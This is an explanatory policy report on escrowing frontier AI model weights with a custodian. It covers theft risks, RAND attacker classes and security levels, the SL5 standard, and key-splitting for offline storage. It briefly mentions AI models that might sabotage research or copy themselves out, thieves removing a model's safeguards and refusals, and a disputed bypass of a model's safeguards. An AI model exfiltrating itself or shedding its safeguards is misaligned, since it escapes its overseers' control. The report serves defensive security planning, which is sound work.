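# Escrow of frontier AI weights as a target for theft

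## What weight escrow is and why states want it

Weight escrow is an arrangement in which a custodian holds a copy of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and makes them available to named states under agreed conditions. The most important condition is a cutoff, when the developer, or the government it answers to, stops serving those states. The term comes from commerce, where a software supplier may lodge its source code with a neutral firm so that a customer can keep the program running if the supplier goes bankrupt. As far as public sources show, nobody runs such a scheme for the most capable AI models. Such a custodian would hold several developers' most valuable files in one place, making it an obvious target for foreign intelligence services and dishonest staff. The case for escrow therefore depends on whether a custodian could protect the weights, and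 on whether thieves would end up with more weights than without it.

### Weights and their size

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts the next fragment of text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, and running the model to get outputs is called inference. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of states that depend on foreign AI, cites estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the 2026 generation, and projections of one to three billion per model for late 2027.

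All that spending produces a fairly small file. *Mistral Large 4* (October 2026), from the French developer Mistral AI, reports a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.05 terabytes, which fits on a single home-computer drive. At two bytes per parameter, the size doubles. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Copying the 1.05-terabyte Mistral file over a connection of one gigabit per second would take roughly two hours and twenty minutes. The leading American developers do not publish parameter counts, so the size of a deposit from them is a guess, but a custodian should probably expect terabytes per model.

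*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, treats access to the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the cost. This is nearly right, but a thief still needs chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the processors that do AI work, for serving Kimi K3. That requirement rules out a thief with only a laptop but is a minor obstacle for a state. A thief can also avoid restrictions that a paying customer faces. Some safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with hacking, are part of the service around the model, and a thief who runs the weights on his own machines can leave them out. He can also train away the refusals that the developer built into the weights.

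### Parties, stages and forms

The depositor is the developer whose weights go into escrow. The custodian holds the weights, the keys to them, or both. A beneficiary state is entitled to the model once the release conditions are met. The depositor's home government may have no formal role, but its export law can forbid both the deposit and the release, so in practice it is also a party.

An escrow begins with the deposit, when the developer sends a copy of the weights to the custodian. The developer has to repeat this for every new model, or the custodian will soon hold only old ones. The delay between a model's first use and its deposit is the deposit lag. The custodian then stores the weights, perhaps for years. It also has to test them at some point, because otherwise a beneficiary state might discover in the middle of a crisis that the file is corrupt, or that the developer deposited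 a weaker model than it promised. Testing means loading the weights onto chips and running them, so a copy that could have stayed offline and untouched has to be taken out of storage. The last stage is release, and its form strongly affects how many people get a chance to steal the weights.

The simplest form of escrow is a handover. The beneficiary state receives the weights, runs them on its own chips and no longer depends on the custodian or the developer. No other form gives it as much protection from a second cutoff. But the state also keeps a complete copy permanently, and the weights are then only as safe as its own computers and staff.

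A custodian could instead run the model on the beneficiary's behalf. Officials and companies in that state would send requests and get answers, much as customers do now, and the weights would stay with one organisation. The custodian would need a data centre big enough to serve a country. It would also have to keep the weights on working chips connected to users, where they would be much more exposed than on a drive in a vault. The host country's government could also close the data centre.

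In a keys-only arrangement, the beneficiary state, or a site on its territory, stores an encrypted copy of the model, and the custodian holds only the key. A thief who breaks into just one of the two places can't run the model, but could copy the encrypted file and decrypt it later if the key leaks. Once the custodian releases the key, the beneficiary has the weights, just as if the custodian had handed over the weights themselves.

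### The June 2026 cutoff

The fear behind weight escrow was fairly abstract until the summer of 2026. Anthropic, an American developer, had been giving selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount in *Access is Not Safety* that Anthropic opened the programme to European bodies, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, on 2 June. A week later it launched Fable 5, a related model for general use.

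On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", according to his letter as quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence without issuing a general rule. A disputed method of getting round the model's safeguards seems to have prompted the order. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Businesses using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski note that these businesses had no contractual remedy.

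The government eased the restriction on 26 June by letting Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a select group of companies and agencies, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to public use the next day, after an absence of eighteen days. Accounts of Europe's access to Mythos conflict. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say access returned on 1 July, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward that day to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about getting it. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

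Governments outside the United States and China were concerned less about how long the interruption lasted than about how easily it happened. The order came without published criteria and, at first, without exceptions for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington could deny the GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for Galileo. They advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees of continued access and, as a fallback, to store weights locally with enough chips to run them.

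At present a fallback of that kind has to be an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. These models are good, but in the summer of 2026 they trailed closed models on the tasks that worry defence ministries. When the British and American government testing institutes assessed Kimi K3 that July, it achieved the most serious grade of software break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have had less of this capability. Escrow appeals to states because it would make a copy of a stronger, closed model available to them as a fallback. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey would prefer that mid-sized states instead pool their chips, power and researchers to train a frontier model together, which would also give them a say in how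 safely it is trained.

An escrow might not have helped in June, because a custodian on American soil would have been under the same law as Anthropic. A custodian abroad would have been in an awkward position too, because the licence requirement covered re-export, meaning transfer from one foreign country to another, as well as export. Lodging the weights abroad might itself need permission. In January 2025 the Biden administration made the weights of the largest closed models subject to export licences, and although the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, the statute behind it is still in force. An escrow therefore provides insurance only if Washington consents in advance and cannot withdraw that consent, or if the custodian is willing and able to defy Washington. Both conditions favour a store outside the United States, beyond the direct protection of American security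 agencies.

The interruption lasted only eighteen days, which weakens the case for the handover form of escrow in particular. A custodian that had handed over the weights of Fable 5 in the first week could not have taken them back when Anthropic's service returned. Running the model for the affected states would have met the need, and the custodian could have stopped once the service was back.

### Existing proposals

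Nobody appears to have published a full plan for weight escrow. Several authors have come close with different approaches, and some address theft more thoroughly than others.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) use the word "escrow" in passing in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They describe a security processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing and can prove what the chip has computed or stop it from computing certain things. One use they consider is keeping any state from pulling too far ahead, by having chips block the deployment of a new model until its developer has shared it with certain other parties. They concede that this rule would be hard to build without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow provider. They think it more likely that states would expect models to be shared, perhaps at a market price, and enforce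 this by other means.

Aarne and Petrie propose using the chips themselves to prevent theft. The receiving state could run the model privately, and nobody could take it back, but the hardware would keep the weights from being copied off the chips. For a beneficiary state this is close to ideal. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that an attacker who wants to break rules on training must compromise a large number of chips, while one who wants to extract a model may need only one. If copies ran on thousands of protected chips in many countries, each chip would give a thief another chance to extract the weights. Aarne and Petrie do not discuss how the third party would guard its own copy.

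Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes something closer to a handover, but one that happens at the start instead of waiting for a cutoff. He imagines the United States and its allies training frontier models in a joint project. Members could use the models through a central service, which he considers safer, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. He models the transfer on a uranium enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations under international inspection. An AI agency would similarly monitor the licensed holders to detect copying and prevent them from retraining the models for dangerous purposes.

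Belfield wants the project's computers to withstand espionage by states, citing the upper end of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, and would put American national security staff in charge of protecting the training site. He also grants that Washington may see every added ally as an added risk, and recalls Klaus Fuchs, the physicist with British citizenship who passed atomic secrets to Moscow. He gives less detail about security abroad, which an escrow would need. He would allow the weights to travel abroad if the information system is "sufficiently secure", but does not work out what that would require of a licensed company in, say, Seoul or The Hague.

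A draft treaty in *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research group Forethought, sets the highest bar for access to the weights. It proposes a body that would build AI able to do nearly all human work, with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, possibly by secret sharing, which lets a set number of holders rebuild a secret while fewer learn nothing. This is close to the keys-only form, but escrow is meant to give a state access to a model when others would deny it, whereas Forethought wants to prevent any one country from taking control.

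The treaty text defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal even with a state-level cyberattack, but it doesn't specify how to meet that standard. Dividing the stored copy would not be enough to secure the model, because any data centre that runs it needs the working weights, and Forethought would also spread the project's data centres across member countries, with half of the computing power in the United States and half elsewhere.

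The most careful treatment of escrow as an institution, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), is about goods other than AI weights. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. One speculative answer is for it to place money, assets or computer chips with an independent third party and forfeit them if it breaks its word. They worry about when the depositor should get the goods back, and about how large a deposit must be for its loss to hurt a country that AI had made vastly richer. A depositor with such AI might also simply seize the goods by force. As a partial remedy, they suggest letting the custodian destroy the deposit as soon as it sees an attack.

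Weights change these incentives because the depositor keeps the original. It has no need to steal the deposit and loses nothing if the custodian destroys it. A developer's home government that regretted the arrangement would be more likely to destroy the copy, or the equipment for running it, than to steal it. The main theft risk comes from outsiders, or from a beneficiary state that does not want to wait for the release conditions. Destroying the deposit can help the custodian against a slow or visible raid, but not after a copy has been taken.

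None of these papers designs the depository's building, computers, staff rules, or procedure for moving a model in and out. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published security design for a weight depository. Judging whether one could work therefore requires reasoning from similar cases, chiefly how developers protect weights at their own sites and how several parties handle other secrets they share.

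### Why a stolen copy is a permanent loss

Copying model weights leaves the original files intact, so a custodian can't detect the theft by taking inventory, as it could with uranium or gold. Nuclear inspectors compare what a plant has received with what it holds and what it has shipped, and a shortfall means that someone may have diverted material. The only evidence of copied weights is in access records and network logs. A skilled intruder, or an administrator with the right permissions, may be able to alter those, so a custodian could go years without discovering a theft.

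A weight depository's clean record is hard to interpret because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. The operators of a bullion vault can check for theft by counting the bars. A depository with no known thefts may be well guarded, or a theft may have gone undetected, and the states and developers that rely on it have no sure way to tell which.

Stolen weights also cannot be recovered the way a stolen gold bar can, because police who find the drive cannot show that it held the only copy. Changing the depository's passwords or encryption keys afterwards does nothing to a copy that the thief can already read. A theft is therefore as final as an open release, but it happens without the deliberation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal on open-weight models, would make openness depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A thief applies no such test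 and may pass the weights on to buyers who would have failed it. Learning of a theft early would still help, since software makers could hurry to repair the flaws that the stolen model is good at finding.

Insurance and compensation could cover only part of the harm from stolen weights. The developer would still have its model and would lose only exclusive control of it, a commercial loss that money could in principle make good. The harm from a hostile state with an unrestricted copy would fall on other people, many of them in countries that never joined the escrow. When locks fail, guards of bullion and fissile material can still use inventory checks, pursuit and recovery. A weight custodian has much less recourse after a theft, so nearly all of its protection has to work before the first copy gets out.

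## The attackers and the security level they call for

A custodian cannot recover stolen weights, so it has to decide in advance how capable a thief to prepare for. Most of the terms used in that decision come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and sorted attackers and defences into five matching grades.

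### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts individual operations into five classes, called operational capacities and numbered OC1 to OC5. Each class is defined by rough upper limits on people, time and money. The same intelligence service can run operations in different classes, for example by putting a small team on one target for a few months and a thousand people on another for years. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in full and extends the scheme from weights to research ideas.

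| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
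| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A few top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The budgets cover only the operation. A state also has legal cover, the power to intercept communications, and reusable tools from earlier operations. RAND therefore warns that the market price of an attack, such as the $500,000 someone might pay for a flaw in a web browser, overstates what the attack costs a state.

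OC3 includes both gangs of skilled hackers and lone, unhappy researchers with little money but a valid pass, because robust defence against either costs about the same.

The important boundary for a custodian is between OC4 and OC5. The most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so a custodian of frontier weights should expect to face some of them. OC5 covers only such a state's handful of highest-priority operations, and it is much harder to say whether a custodian would be a target.

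### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real organisations.

| Group | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software flaws, including ones unknown to the maker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords |
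| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in the system that checks permissions |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Configuration mistakes, less secure extra copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, training an imitation on the model's outputs |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching computers that have no network link, reading stray electromagnetic signals, wiretaps |
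| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, software or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planting job candidates |

Strength in one group doesn't make up for weakness in another, since a thief needs only one complete path. For each vector, the experts scored from 1 (lowest) to 5 how likely a single operation in each class would be to carry it out against an average technology company. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that has planned only for criminals may never have considered those eight.

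The experts mostly agreed about ordinary computer hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical entry, supply chains, human agents and unusual ways into networks. A custodian that keeps the weights offline closes many of the ordinary hacking routes, so its security depends on the routes that experts find hardest to judge.

From the developer's point of view, the entry for less secure extra copies also covers escrow, because a thief could steal the model from the custodian even if the developer's own copy were perfectly secure.

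### Five levels of protection

RAND matches each class of attacker with a security level that should stop it, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below. The lowest two, SL1 and SL2, amount to good ordinary practice. The organisation uses a reputable cloud provider, requires multifactor login, updates its software promptly and keeps encrypted weights off employees' own machines. At SL2 it also hires outsiders to test its defences. RAND does not expect SL2 to stop an insider.

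At SL3, the organisation keeps the weights in a few closely managed places, reduces the number of people with access, and lets those who still have it use the model only through software that makes the weights difficult to copy. More than one person must approve sensitive actions.

At SL4 the organisation no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Where the technology allows, it runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. SL5 adds a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, mathematical verification of key hardware, and in-house or extremely reliable suppliers. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

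RAND also claims less for its highest security level, SL5. It says a system at each of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". A custodian could therefore fully meet SL5 and still lose the weights to an OC5 operation.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It expected that some of the work could take years and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND thought that protecting models in everyday use was the harder part and needed more research and development. For all other copies, it recommended complete isolation from outside networks and rules strict enough to stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

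Two SL5 measures conflict with the purpose of an escrow. RAND would allow no back-up method of recovering a key, so a custodian that lost its key would lose access to the deposited weights. RAND would also put security far ahead of availability, but availability is what a beneficiary state wants from an escrow. A custodian that keeps spare keys and a fast release procedure to reassure its beneficiaries therefore departs from SL5 on both measures.

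### The first SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into requirements that engineers could build to. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. This first version (0.1) covers only items that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programmes.

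The core of the design is the weight enclave, a set of computers in one building that hold the weights and do all the work that needs direct access to them. The enclave sits inside a larger air-gapped network, which has no link to the outside world. The enclave runs only code that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave, so even an undetected thief would need an impractically long time to get the weights out.

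Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the cap to each organisation. At 100 kilobits per second, a thief using the whole link would need about two years and eight months to extract the 1.05-terabyte Mistral model described earlier. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary, and it doesn't stop a thief who can carry a drive out of the building.

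Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, because the standard forbids direct network links between enclaves. If an escrow followed the standard, a courier would carry each new model from the developer to the custodian.

The building follows American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Interlocking double doors stop anyone from following an authorised person in, and shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from leaking. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or fifteen if staff have locked it in approved containers. Two people with the organisation's highest clearance must always be present, and they escort everyone else.

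The AI chips must also deny the host computer access to their memory, encrypt the data that passes between them, and resist physical tampering. Chips now on sale do not meet all these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell processors depend on the host's central processor for some of these protections, and commercial makers do not design against physical attack. This problem matters only to a custodian that tests or runs the weights rather than just storing them.

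The draft leaves much to later versions. It does not yet map the many ordinary controls in existing American high-security baselines onto SL5. It counts AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a threat, but includes no measures against that threat in particular. It also lists open questions, including whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links from the most capable states.

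The task force has not settled how to screen staff who are not American, or whether an organisation that certifies its own building gives anyone real assurance. These are among its smaller open questions, but they would matter a great deal to an international custodian. Some of the stronger equipment the task force mentions, such as network encryptors approved by the US National Security Agency, is available only to the American government and its contractors. A custodian abroad would need the US government's cooperation to get it, or a substitute from another state.

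The draft is also limited to development, training and internal use on a network with no publicly accessible parts, and makes no provision for serving outside users. A custodian that stored weights and ran occasional tests could follow it fairly closely, but one that served a beneficiary state's ministries over the internet would need a different design.

Thiergart and colleagues describe no site that anyone has built or tested to these requirements. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, is more optimistic about timing and claims that organisations could build SL5 centres today with proven technologies. These centres would run already trained models, using one-way data links and mathematical proofs for critical components. The report also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so "proven" must refer to the individual parts. Nobody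 has yet shown that they work together. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the American standards agency, is at an earlier stage. It analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.

### Who would attack a custodian

Rival states outside the scheme would have the clearest motive. They want the capability, have no legal route to it, and can run the model once they have it. RAND illustrates such states' resources with a 2023 remark by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Instead of attacking the custodian's vault, a rival could intercept a courier, compromise a supplier, or get an agent hired and leave him in place for years.

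A beneficiary state is harder to defend against because it has legitimate reasons to work closely with the custodian. It may send inspectors, second staff to the custodian, or hold part of a key. RAND's attack vectors include candidate placement and access that the organisation has approved, and a beneficiary could attempt either while appearing to participate normally. Its motive is weaker than a rival's, since it will get the model anyway if a cutoff comes. But a government that doubts the custodian would act in time may prefer to have a copy now. It could also try to trigger a release instead of stealing the weights, for example by forging evidence that a developer has cut it off.

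The depositor's home state is more likely to disable the deposit than to steal it. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, so a custodian that planned from it alone could overlook sabotage. The SL5 standard does treat integrity and availability as goals alongside secrecy, and the building rules it applies depend on whether the organisation fears sabotage as well as theft. For an American model, the home state also has unusual opportunities, because American companies design many of the chips and security devices the custodian would buy.

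The host state has authority over the escrow site. Its police respond to the alarms, and its courts can order the doors opened. RAND's 38 attack vectors include armed break-in and military takeover, but RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that wants to copy the weights in secret. It warns that organisations will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders. Shielding and guards can't keep the host out, because it can send a larger force. A custodian can choose its host carefully and keep something essential, such as part of the decryption key, in another country.

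Criminals fall mostly into OC3. They could sell the weights or demand money for not publishing them, and neither would require enough chips to run the model. A gang with no interest in geopolitics might therefore sell the weights to a state that did not want to be seen stealing them. Depositors may also want each other's weights, and RAND puts industrial espionage in OC3 too. Each developer would be storing its most valuable product in a building that its competitors may have a right to inspect.

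### The concentration argument

The main security objection to escrow is that it gathers several developers' weights in one place. Breaking into a well-defended site takes a lot of work regardless of how much is stored there, because the attacker has to learn its routines, recruit someone inside and find flaws in its particular equipment. Much the same work that would get an attacker one company's models from a developer might get five companies' models from a custodian with five depositors. An operation that isn't worth mounting for any one company's models can therefore be worth mounting for all of them together. A state that had ranked each developer as a standard target may then rank the custodian as a top priority, so the custodian faces OC5 where each depositor alone faced OC4. If so, the custodian needs a higher security level than any of its depositors.

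The argument assumes that one intrusion gives the thief access to every deposit. Separate rooms, keys and staff for each deposit would make the thief repeat much of the effort. The total value to a thief also grows more slowly than the number of deposits, since a state that has stolen the best model gains less from the second best and very little from the fifth. Depositors could also share the cost of one very secure site that none of them would have built alone.

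A developer's own premises also hold algorithms and training data, as well as weights. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) cites this as one reason for "an unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centres that train frontier models. A state that wants to build its own next model may learn more from the developer's premises than from a custodian's vault.

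These replies weaken the argument but do not defeat it. A state that mainly wants to get working models from several developers quickly would still find the custodian the better target. Developers also keep their own copies after making a deposit, so the custodian is an additional target.

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a paper by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, made a similar case against a different kind of escrow. It opposed government demands for guaranteed access to encrypted messages and data. One way to provide that access is to store spare decryption keys with a trusted body, but anyone who steals the keys can read everything they protect. The paper concluded that such access would "open doors through which criminals and malicious nation-states can attack" the people whom the police want to protect. The Internet Society quoted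 this conclusion and reported strong support for the paper among internet engineers.

Much of this carries over to weights. In both cases a trusted body holds secrets it does not itself need, for use in exceptional circumstances, and a thief can copy them while leaving the originals in place. Once a copy is out, the custodian's good intentions protect nobody. A weight escrow that holds only keys is literally key escrow, except that the keys protect a model instead of private messages.

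The comparison is weaker on frequency of access. Police would want message keys in many cases, often within hours, so the store would have to stay readily accessible to many officials. A weight custodian might release a model once in ten years, or never, so it can keep the deposit offline, require several people to approve a release, and take days to complete one. The June 2026 cutoff lasted eighteen days, so even a release that took a week would have been of some use.

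Weights are also harder to steal than encryption keys because they are much larger. They run to terabytes, so a cap on outgoing data can protect them. A typical key is 32 bytes long, short enough for a member of staff to copy onto a scrap of paper, so a cap would not protect it. Keys-only escrow loses part of this advantage, because a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the key.

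Another difference is that spies can already try to steal frontier weights from developers' and cloud companies' machines, without any escrow. In the strongest forms of encrypted messaging, only the people in the conversation hold the keys, so storing spare ones creates a new danger. Weight escrow also leaves the developer's normal service unchanged, whereas guaranteed police access changes the systems that everyone uses.

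Theft of weights is harder to remedy than a leak of keys, because nobody can make a stolen copy of a model stop working. After a key leak, a company can issue new keys to protect future messages, although the thief keeps the old ones. *Keys Under Doormats* supports the claim that an escrow attracts attackers, but doesn't settle whether a custodian could keep them out.

### What AI adds to the attack

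RAND collected its experts' scores before AI models could do much hacking unaided. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured how fast this is changing. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each hacking task in a set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. Its estimate in November 2025 had been eight months. At the newer rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with slightly less than threefold at the older one. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends. They succeeded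 so often on the longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours, that the test could barely measure their ability.

AISI also tests whether models can plan and carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It finished the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The networks were small and had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model initial access. AISI cautions that the results do not show how models would perform against defended systems, and that its trend line is not a forecast. The British and American tests of July 2026 mentioned earlier are consistent with these results.

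AI can supply skilled labour, which is most of what separates RAND's OC2 attackers from OC3 and part of what separates OC3 from OC4. A small criminal group with a good model may now be able to do work that RAND's table assigns to a much larger team. AI does not supply legal cover, access to telephone exchanges, or an agent who has worked inside a supplier for ten years. The most capable states already have these, and AI mainly lets them run more operations at once and find software flaws faster. A custodian should probably treat RAND's 2024 scores for the lower classes as too low, while its description of OC5 needs less revision.

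A sealed store is better placed than a developer to withstand attackers who use AI tools to find software flaws. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines, which gives these tools a lot to search. A custodian that only stores weights needs very little software, and can use the same tools to check all of it before sealing the store. But it may have to rely for years on equipment it can't easily update, while the attackers' tools keep improving. A thief who stole a deposited model that was good at hacking could also use it to plan the next theft.

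### The level a deposit needs

The required security level depends on the most capable operation that someone is likely to mount, which for current frontier weights is OC5. Models such as Mythos have obvious uses for an intelligence service, and a single theft from an escrow store could yield several developers' latest models. An SL4 site should stop most of the standard operations that a leading state runs by the hundred, but it would not be enough if even one such state made the custodian a top priority.

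That conclusion depends on a guess about foreign governments' priorities, which outsiders cannot check. The guess could be wrong, especially while states can find easier targets. *TIME*'s *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that found neither data centres nor AI companies secure enough to stop state-level theft of weights. A thief with easier options might leave an SL4 custodian alone, but this would become less likely as developers improve their security, and a custodian that had prepared for a lesser attacker could not undo its mistake. SL5 is the safer requirement for current models, though no one has yet demonstrated it.

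Older models need less security. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that its developer has made public. A thief would gain little from a closed model once an open-weight model equals it in every ability that makes theft dangerous. The developer would still have some commercial interest in protecting the weights, because they can reveal part of how it built them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but SL3 should be enough for that. SL4 seems reasonable for models that have fallen behind the frontier but still lead the open ones, since few states would mount a top-priority operation to steal them.

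A model's age alone is a poor guide to the security level it needs. An old model may still have a dangerous skill that no open model has matched, so the custodian would have to test for such skills before lowering the level. It would also have to store older deposits apart from new ones, because if the same staff and keys can open both, the whole store needs SL5.

### Whether any system can stop a top-priority operation

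RAND's experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be sufficient against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, no amount of spending can protect a custodian from such an operation.

Optimists can point to limits that don't depend on outwitting the attacker. Data cannot leave through a cable faster than the hardware allows, and removing the cable closes that route entirely. RAND says it excluded measures that need novel research, or whose feasibility is unknown, from its SL5 benchmark, although several of the measures it included still need development. Its 2026 design relies on removing every feature that a secure centre can do without, so that engineers can check what is left. A site built for one purpose can accept restrictions that would be unworkable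 for a company whose researchers need to try new code every day.

Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND lists organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, including several American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme and Google. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the known cases understate the danger. RAND also assumes that states have attack methods it has not listed. Every custodian depends on people and suppliers, and a state with a billion dollars and several years can try to compromise both.

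A more practical objection is that full isolation and trusted suppliers for every part are expensive and slow, and managers under pressure tend to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. In RAND's interviews, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, so the pressure would fall on these. If the organisation can certify its own building, as the SL5 draft allows, outsiders might never learn that the measures had been weakened.

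No test can settle whether a custodian could withstand an OC5 operation. A custodian that reports no theft may have stopped such an operation, failed to notice a successful one, or never faced one. Hired testers can find weaknesses, but they cannot match a thousand specialists with decades of secret access. The pessimists have somewhat stronger evidence, because they can point to documented failures and the optimists only to designs. However, most of those failures involved systems that many people used every day.

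The claim that SL5 would "plausibly" stop "most" OC5 operations is therefore about the strongest anyone can defend, and it is more credible for some custodians than for others. A custodian also only needs to protect a deposit until open models match it. If that will happen within two years, a defence that delays the thief for three is enough. Such a delay is most plausible for encrypted weights on a drive that no one has reason to touch, and least plausible for a model that answers requests all day, because its weights must be readable inside a working machine.

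## Storing weights offline under divided keys

A custodian that only stores a deposit must guard a terabytes-long encrypted file and a key of a few dozen bytes, and a thief needs both. The custodian can keep the file on drives with no network connection. It can also divide the key among several people in different countries, so that none of them can decrypt the file alone.

Escrow holders can borrow much of the procedure from the way a single key on which the internet relies is protected. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The key signing key (KSK) of its top level, the root zone, lets computers check that DNS answers are genuine. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, looks after this key, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the rules in detail.

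### Encrypting the model at the developer

The developer first generates a random 256-bit number, the file key, and uses it to encrypt the weights with a standard cipher such as AES. Encrypting a 1.05-terabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes about eighteen minutes. Nobody can find the file key by trial and error, so even a state would try to steal it instead.

The file key then has to reach the custodian without anyone reading it on the way. The developer can lock it with a public key, which need not be secret. Only the matching private key, called the release key, can unlock it, and the custodian controls that key. The developer sends the locked file key along with the encrypted weights and erases its own unlocked copy.

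The weights are most exposed during encryption, because the computer that encrypts them has to read them first. An intruder who controls that computer can save a second copy of the weights or record the file key. If the random number generator is faulty, the intruder may be able to guess the key. The intruder could also replace the custodian's public key with their own, so that the developer encrypts the file key in a form the intruder can decrypt. IANA requires precautions against this kind of substitution when it distributes the DNS root zone's public key. A developer could send someone to check in person that the fingerprint of the key it received matches the custodian's.

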